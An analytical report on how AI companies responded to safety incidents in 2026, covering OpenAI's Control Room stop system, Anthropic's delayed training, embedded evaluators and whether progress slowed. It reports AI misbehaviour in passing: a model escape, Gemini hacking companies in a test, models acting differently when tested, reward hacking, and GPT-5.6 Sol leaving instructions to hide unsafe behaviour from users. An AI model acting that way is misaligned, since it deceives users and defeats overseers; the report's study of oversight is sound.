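OpenAI addressed the slow shutdown more directly on November 9, when it introduced a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If someone revokes that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request.

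The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop. In September most of the delay came earlier, while staff tried to work out what to do, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the monitor can now give the order itself, which probably matters more than the switch's speed. This could remove the hesitation, but it would also cause some false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room, how many stops were false alarms, or how the system performed in any independent test.

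### What Anthropic has done and what it plans

In August Anthropic saw no need for a pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Claude models had by then entered other organisations' systems in tests run without the usual safeguards. By late October Anthropic had decided to delay its next model.

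Amodei listed Anthropic's voluntary measures in his November 30 essay. The table separates finished work from plans, using details from Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Measure | Stage at the end of November |
|---|---|
| Fix more than 18,000 security flaws in internal systems | Done |
| Move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring | Done |
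| Move more than 100 further staff, including senior team leaders | Under way |
| Train and run the most sensitive models only on tightly restricted computers | Begun; more research is to move there later |
| Replace outside software with software written in-house | Under way |
| Improve training data and reinforcement learning environments for better alignment | Under way |
| Start pre-training the next model in January instead of November | In force; Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready |
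| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | On trial |

Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new advanced models while continuing to update its Mythos and Fable products, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These measures are not permanent rules yet, and Amodei calls them first steps that the company hopes to formalise over time.

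#### The six-week delay

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic postponed it by at least six weeks to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, and continued small-scale research in the meantime. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic led its closest rival by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

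*Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also released new models on September 22 and November 9, so customers noticed little. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

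These are fair criticisms, but the newsletter also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic listed the delay as a business risk in the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, more than a month before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry. A false statement in the prospectus could have brought lawsuits, so the company probably did move the date.

It is harder to know whether Anthropic would have waited anyway. According to the prospectus, the reason for the delay was protection against theft, which a company also has commercial reasons to want. The work on alignment is better evidence of concern about safety. Outsiders also cannot rule out that a practical obstacle, like the unfinished data centre in the Larkfield example, would have delayed the run regardless.

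#### The smaller measures

The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose. During those two weeks, Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research once it has judged internal use to be safe. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. The two often overlap. For example, a technique that makes an agent less likely to go off course also makes it more useful. The trial still gives researchers two weeks to study a model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

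Another 100 people would be roughly 2% of Anthropic's staff, based on the total of about 5,500 implied by Trask's count in July. The transfers are a bigger loss to the work of training and running models than that percentage suggests, because the people moved in the first round came mostly from the teams that do this work, and some of those who follow lead such teams.

Replacing outside software helps security because attackers often get in through a supplier's product. It also advertises Claude, which Anthropic uses to write the replacements. Mynavi News reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after investors read about the replacements. Anthropic might well have replaced the software even if it had no worries about AI risk.

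### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses that researchers at each company had independently discovered in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always been there, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

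After using unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in encryption, OpenAI and Anthropic promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to publish. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, they also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks on encryption. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* adds that they will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

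This secrecy was new for Anthropic. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Claude found better attacks on two other encryption methods. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so publishing them did much less harm. By keeping quiet in December, both companies gave up a chance to show off a remarkable result, though a company caught hiding such a finding from the government would have suffered far more.

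The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". They did not announce a pause and appear to be continuing the research.

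That reply is awkward for two companies that had endorsed pacing, because opponents of pacing say much the same about AI development as a whole. The cases do differ, because once researchers find a weakness in encryption, defenders can begin to replace it, so the research directly reduces the danger, whereas training a more capable model doesn't automatically give anyone a way to control it. The argument is still convenient for the companies, and it would be stronger if an independent cryptographer with access to the findings agreed that continuing is safer.

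### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

Much less is public about changes at the other three companies. According to KTVU's timeline, Google admitted on September 18 that Gemini had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber capabilities. Google disclosed this after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. The timeline also lists Meta's August incident. It gives no details of how either company changed its training or testing afterwards, but it is a list of incidents, and companies often tighten internal controls without announcing them.

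Before 2026, Google DeepMind required internal councils to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold, according to the overview *All the lab's AI safety plans*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) mentions Musk's public support for Amodei's September proposal, but that support does not show a change inside SpaceXAI's lab. Outsiders cannot judge controls that these companies have not described. The plans due from all three by December 31 under the White House accord should make comparison easier.

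### Repairs and precautions compared

The table applies the four tests to the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Change | Repair or precaution | Cost | Likely anyway? | Can outsiders check it? | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause and monitoring | Mostly repair | Two weeks of some training; about 20% more computing for monitored work | In part | Barely | The pause ended; monitoring continues |
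| OpenAI's September pause and internet ban | Repair | Up to 11 days of work on its best models; one model abandoned | In part | Barely | The pause ended; the ban continues |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Precaution | Lost or delayed sales | Less likely | Yes | OpenAI still cited it in November |
| OpenAI's safety cases and Control Room | Mostly repair | Staff time and slower releases | In part | Not yet | Too early to tell |
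| Anthropic's training delay | Precaution | At least six weeks | Unclear | Barely, though the prospectus helps | Due to end in January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Precaution | Small | Unlikely | Not yet | On trial |
| Joint limits on cryptography findings | Precaution | Publicity; an early upgrade | In part | The government can, to some extent | Too early to tell |

Fixing a problem is usually weaker evidence that a company's attitude has changed than taking a precaution, because any company whose agents hack other businesses has to stop them, if only to avoid lawsuits. But in September OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models and abandoned one of them, when the leak only required it to close the gap and restart the run. That is hard to explain by legal caution alone.

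OpenAI later used that pause to argue for common standards. In their November 30 post, Altman and Brockman said that the pause had hurt OpenAI competitively and that shared rules would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but it also suggests that OpenAI may be less willing to pause again if its rivals don't.

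## How independent are the evaluators inside the companies?

Outsiders can check very little of what OpenAI and Anthropic say they changed in their labs. Embedded evaluators are supposed to fix this. In October 2026 Anthropic admitted a team from METR on terms fairly close to those Amodei had promised. OpenAI's four agreements, announced in November, are shorter and much narrower. Both companies can remove evidence from what the evaluators publish, and no law requires either to let the evaluators stay.

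### From the promise to the contracts

On September 12 Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. Their first task would be to check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Altman said only that OpenAI would "do the same", so it is fair to judge OpenAI by Amodei's description.

Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one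 lab from working at another at the same time.

By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. It told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its discussions accurately, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

The evaluators were also pressuring the companies. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

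### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

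The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, since an evaluator who can't see a new design may struggle to judge whether it makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

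These terms apply only to METR, which has the highest of the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the middle level will see less but have similar rights to publish. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic is still working out arrangements with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held talks with Hugging Face.

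Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That right lets it block a report that is correct but embarrassing. New evaluators could misread internal data, but Anthropic could correct their mistakes by commenting on a draft.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16, in the same week that California sued the company over what the state called a loss of control of its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

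The four organisations have different jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test OpenAI's claims that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment, of the monitoring system, but not on its scope.
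- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight more weeks, with broader access, in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers fix problems.

These assessments cover much more than the finished product. Apollo, for example, can see the reasoning and rewards recorded during reinforcement learning and can question versions of a model saved partway through training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

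However, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first job on Amodei's list. After the September escape, an evaluator doing that job could have checked how quickly staff now respond to alerts. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed work is narrower than METR proposed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
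|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion by models | One training run (METR); alignment tests (Transluce); model internals (Goodfire) |
| Access to training | Internal systems, except model architecture | Selected data, records and partly trained models | METR and Goodfire examine training; Transluce examines tests made after the main training |
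| Length | Ongoing, as promised | Four months | Six weeks for Transluce; unclear for the others |
| Who pays | METR accepts no fees | Unclear | METR accepts no fees; unclear for the others |
| Right to publish | Yes | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models; Goodfire will publish some findings |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information |
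| Delay | No right to delay announced | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Veto | No | Not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Results on internal-only models stay private at Transluce; otherwise unclear |
| Who can end it | Unclear, but no law makes Anthropic continue | Ends after the pilot; early exit unclear | Unclear, but no law makes OpenAI renew |

### Less than an employee's access

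Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

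Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but gives it a lot of influence over what Apollo can report about problems that left no written record.

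Some former employees reacted more strongly. Mikita Balesni, who left OpenAI while outside assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access, says he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access. According to Zvi, Balesni was one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and see the November terms as a retreat. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

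OpenAI replies that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. This reasonably describes a pilot, but OpenAI had already run one in the summer, and Altman promised in September to do the same as Anthropic.

The companies have real reason to worry about secrets. Someone who learns how a leading lab trains its models could save a competitor months of work, and hackers target evaluators too. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Strict rules on devices and data are a sensible response to this risk, but they are no reason to keep an evaluator who already works on a company computer, under a duty of confidentiality,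 from speaking freely with staff.

### What evaluators have found so far

METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring during a trial of embedded evaluation from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes tight conditions. Each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In March, a METR employee had also found several weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring after attacking it for three weeks.

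From August 12 to October 29, METR examined data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on November 5 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

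Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says this work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. So it is not evidence that Anthropic has kept its September promise, though it does show how the company treats an evaluator with awkward findings. METR published two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares, and less than two months after Amodei called for slower progress.

The finding also conflicted with Anthropic's own assessment. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress, the threshold in its policy, and it invited METR to examine that claim. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

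By METR's central figures, the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, so AI alone raised it to about 1.8, just short of a doubling. But METR's range extends well above that, and under Anthropic's policy a doubling need only be plausible, so Cotra's reading seems more natural. Although METR can publish the evidence, Anthropic still decides whether its own threshold applies.

Anthropic removed much of that evidence from the public version, including most of what METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going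 faster.

This is a better argument for redaction than trade secrecy alone, because publishing methods for speeding up AI research could increase the danger METR was investigating. However, outsiders cannot tell which redactions guard against that danger and which only protect Anthropic's business. A second evaluator with access to the full report could check METR's reasoning without making those methods public.

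### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. In their daily work, examiners and METR's staff both read internal documents and talk to employees, and both can notice a problem long before it appears in a public report.

Resident bank examiners in the United States have much more power than METR's staff. They work for agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the bank doesn't choose them and can't send them away. They can inspect its records and question its officers under oath, and corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime. If they find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove executives. METR can inspect only what Anthropic agreed to show it. If its staff thought a training run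 was about to go badly wrong, they could warn Anthropic and possibly the public, but they could not stop the run.

Another problem is how few evaluators there are. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compares them with the examiners at large banks, who work in whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic has roughly 900 employees for every METR evaluator. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

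METR has one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential: it can tell the public what it finds. But redactions are more harmful here than they would be in banking, because a bank regulator that knows the full facts can act on them in secret, while METR has to persuade investors, customers or lawmakers to act, and they see only the redacted version.

Legal powers alone are not enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Still, a bank that dislikes its examiners cannot end its supervision. The law Amodei proposed in November would make embedded evaluators compulsory, though a company might still choose which ones to admit.

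### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays

The system for assigning evaluators that Anthropic suggested in June does not exist yet, so Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. They chose well-regarded organisations, and METR has been willing to publish unwelcome results. But the companies can decide whom to invite back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

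METR and Redwood have described experiencing that pressure. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had noticed gaps. They later changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

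Payment seems to be a smaller problem, at least for METR. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In August METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It could keep operating without any one company's goodwill, but donors could not replace the access to models that the company would withdraw.

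Goodfire seems less independent. Zvi thinks its work looks a lot like ordinary contracting, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire's founders value their independence, but if they might one day sell to OpenAI, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

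Donations probably won't pay for evaluators at every large developer. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, audited Google DeepMind for free, but its head, Miles Brundage, has suggested pooled industry funding for larger-scale auditing. If all the companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, no auditor would depend on the company it was examining. The audits that Illinois will require solve only part of this problem, because developers will still pick their auditors.

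### Immature methods

Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model that passes every test is safe or has recognised the tests. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. OpenAI also found that during training its GPT-5.6 Sol model had begun to leave instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

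The best argument for putting evaluators inside companies is that they can examine what models did in training and in everyday work. But six people can't read nearly all of that material, so they will depend on automated tools and the companies' own monitoring. Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning is useful partly because it tests that monitoring instead of assuming it works.

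METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed relies on tasks that are easy to grade, which could exaggerate the real improvement. METR's researchers also disagreed with each other about how to interpret some of the evidence. METR disclosed these doubts, so readers can allow for them. A standard evaluation method would make it easier to tell honest uncertainty from leniency and to compare companies.

### Companies without embedded evaluators

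Anthropic and OpenAI are the only frontier AI companies known to have taken in embedded evaluators since September. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no publicly known arrangement of this kind.

Google and Meta have given outside evaluators some access. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot that METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models so it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the company. AVERI's audit gave Google DeepMind some further outside scrutiny. But these were one-off exercises, and neither Google nor Meta has promised to let evaluators work inside the company on a lasting basis. SpaceXAI did not take part in METR's pilot. All three companies promised to hire auditors under the White House accord, but those auditors do not have to work inside the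 companies.

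## Did AI development slow down?

AI development showed no sign of slowing in the twelve weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, 2026. Companies kept releasing stronger models, AI did more of their research, and the best score on a leading index of AI capabilities rose faster than before. But outsiders, including the few evaluators now inside the companies, can measure only part of this progress. Even fast progress could also be slower than it would have been without extra safety work.

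### What could a company slow down?

A company could slow its training of new models, its internal use of them, their release to customers, or the increase in the share of its research done by AI. Slowing one doesn't necessarily slow the others, and people who call for pacing AI development often don't say which they mean.

Release dates are the easiest evidence to see, but they are a poor measure of the pace of development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that holding back a finished model for safety tests does not slow the growth of capabilities. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches. The delay kept the model's hacking skills away from criminals, but Anthropic's own researchers could still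 use Mythos to build the next model.

| What slows | What to measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Start and end dates of training runs, computing power used, quality of the resulting model | Gains from better methods, or from later stages of training |
| Internal use | Time between finishing a model and using it for research | Staff may carry on with an older model that is nearly as good |
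| Release | Dates and test scores of public models | Stronger models that the company keeps to itself |
| AI's share of AI research | Share of the work that AI leads or completes | Whether the extra work makes the models better |

### What the companies released

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September but released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model family, on October 12 and had added a cheaper model, Muse Ember, by November 9. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots, on November 10. Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest models on the market by December.

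SpaceXAI had already missed Musk's target of a new model every month, and he had promised to "keep accelerating", so a late Grok model is not evidence that he was deliberately slowing development.

A newer model is not better for every purpose. Zvi, in *AI #197*, finds GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. To judge the pace of progress, we therefore need to know how capable the models are as well as their release dates.

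### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*Epoch Capabilities Index*, by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then held the record with 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11. At the earlier rate of 14 points a year, that five-point gain would have taken about 4.3 months. OpenAI had not yet released Astra at the start of September, so the two releases were at most ten weeks, or 2.3 months, apart. Progress between them was at least 1.9 times as fast as the earlier rate.

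That figure could easily change because it depends on two models, and records come in jumps. GPT-6.2 Astra only roughly tied with Fable 5.2 when Epoch tested it in mid-November. If we count up to December 5, when the record was still 174, the pace falls to about 1.4 times the earlier rate.

The scores are also uncertain. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the likely range for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. A true gap of two points between Astra and Fable would represent 1.7 months of progress at the earlier rate, while a gap of eight points would represent almost seven months. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that estimates this uncertainty better and lets Epoch compare two models directly.

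A longer period gives a steadier result. The record rose from 154 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led the index, by about 20 points in just under a year, compared with the usual 14. The change in method makes this comparison approximate, and most of that period came before Amodei's essay.

If progress fell back to 14 points a year, it would still be fast by the standards of 2023. Epoch found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, during the faster period. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026 in three of the four capability measures it examined.

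Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to any calculation of this kind, because nobody has shown that points on a capability index represent equal amounts of ability, the way degrees Celsius represent equal differences in temperature. The step from 169 to 174 could be a much larger or much smaller gain in ability than the step from 125 to 130. The 4.3-month figure therefore measures only how long companies used to take to gain five points, not how much more the new model can do. For these reasons, the index can't prove that progress sped up in the autumn, but it provides no evidence that progress slowed down.

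### Models the public cannot see

A public index often lacks companies' best models, because Anthropic and OpenAI may keep them in-house for months. METR had data on some of these models when it estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. It based the estimate partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

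With the unreleased models included, it is hard to believe that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, though Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see it that way. However, Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

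According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, one of the unreleased models finished training in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The third was probably still in training when Amodei published his essay, or had only just finished. METR stopped collecting data on October 29, less than seven weeks after the essay, so its findings mostly show how fast Anthropic was moving before its chief executive called for a slowdown, not how the company responded.

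Anthropic may have crossed its threshold for automated research well before the essay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed it, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR also said the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

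### Why computing power is a poor gauge

Regulators have often used computing power to decide which models to watch, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Better methods let a company build a stronger model with the same number of chips. Anthropic's safety policy describes an ordinary year as one in which computing power and efficiency each triple. If a law froze computing power, efficiency could still triple, and models could improve as much as if their developers had three times the chips.

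Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capabilities, and that AI may speed up this progress by doing more of the algorithm research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He still considers computing power an important basis for AI research, but wants regulators also to look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

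This also makes an international agreement harder to enforce. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that many slowdown plans rely on monitoring large data centres. If a company can train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Anthropic says it did with most of this year's Claude models, a smaller, less visible data centre might be enough. Another commenter replied that the best of these models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

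### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's answer

In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested measuring progress by pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token. To test it, researchers give it new text and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is that probability, so better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

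OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* links these seemingly small improvements to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason through a problem in writing. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities that nobody can yet name at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

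OpenAI's figures are more evidence against a slowdown. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then fell sharply by GPT-6.2 and further for an unreleased model. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may explain the shape of the curve. Zvi doubts this but cannot rule it out.

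Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The table uses figures from his paper, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

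| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is much more capable.

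Kaplan also warns that companies could respond to a limit on loss by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards teach models to maximise their score instead of doing what their developers want. Anthropic's larger models score better on its automated tests of misalignment, so restricting pretraining might favour worse-behaved models. But Kaplan concedes that more capable models are also better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes those scores hard to interpret. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells large models.

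He would combine several measures instead:

- scores on capability benchmarks after all stages of training
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research
- checks by embedded evaluators
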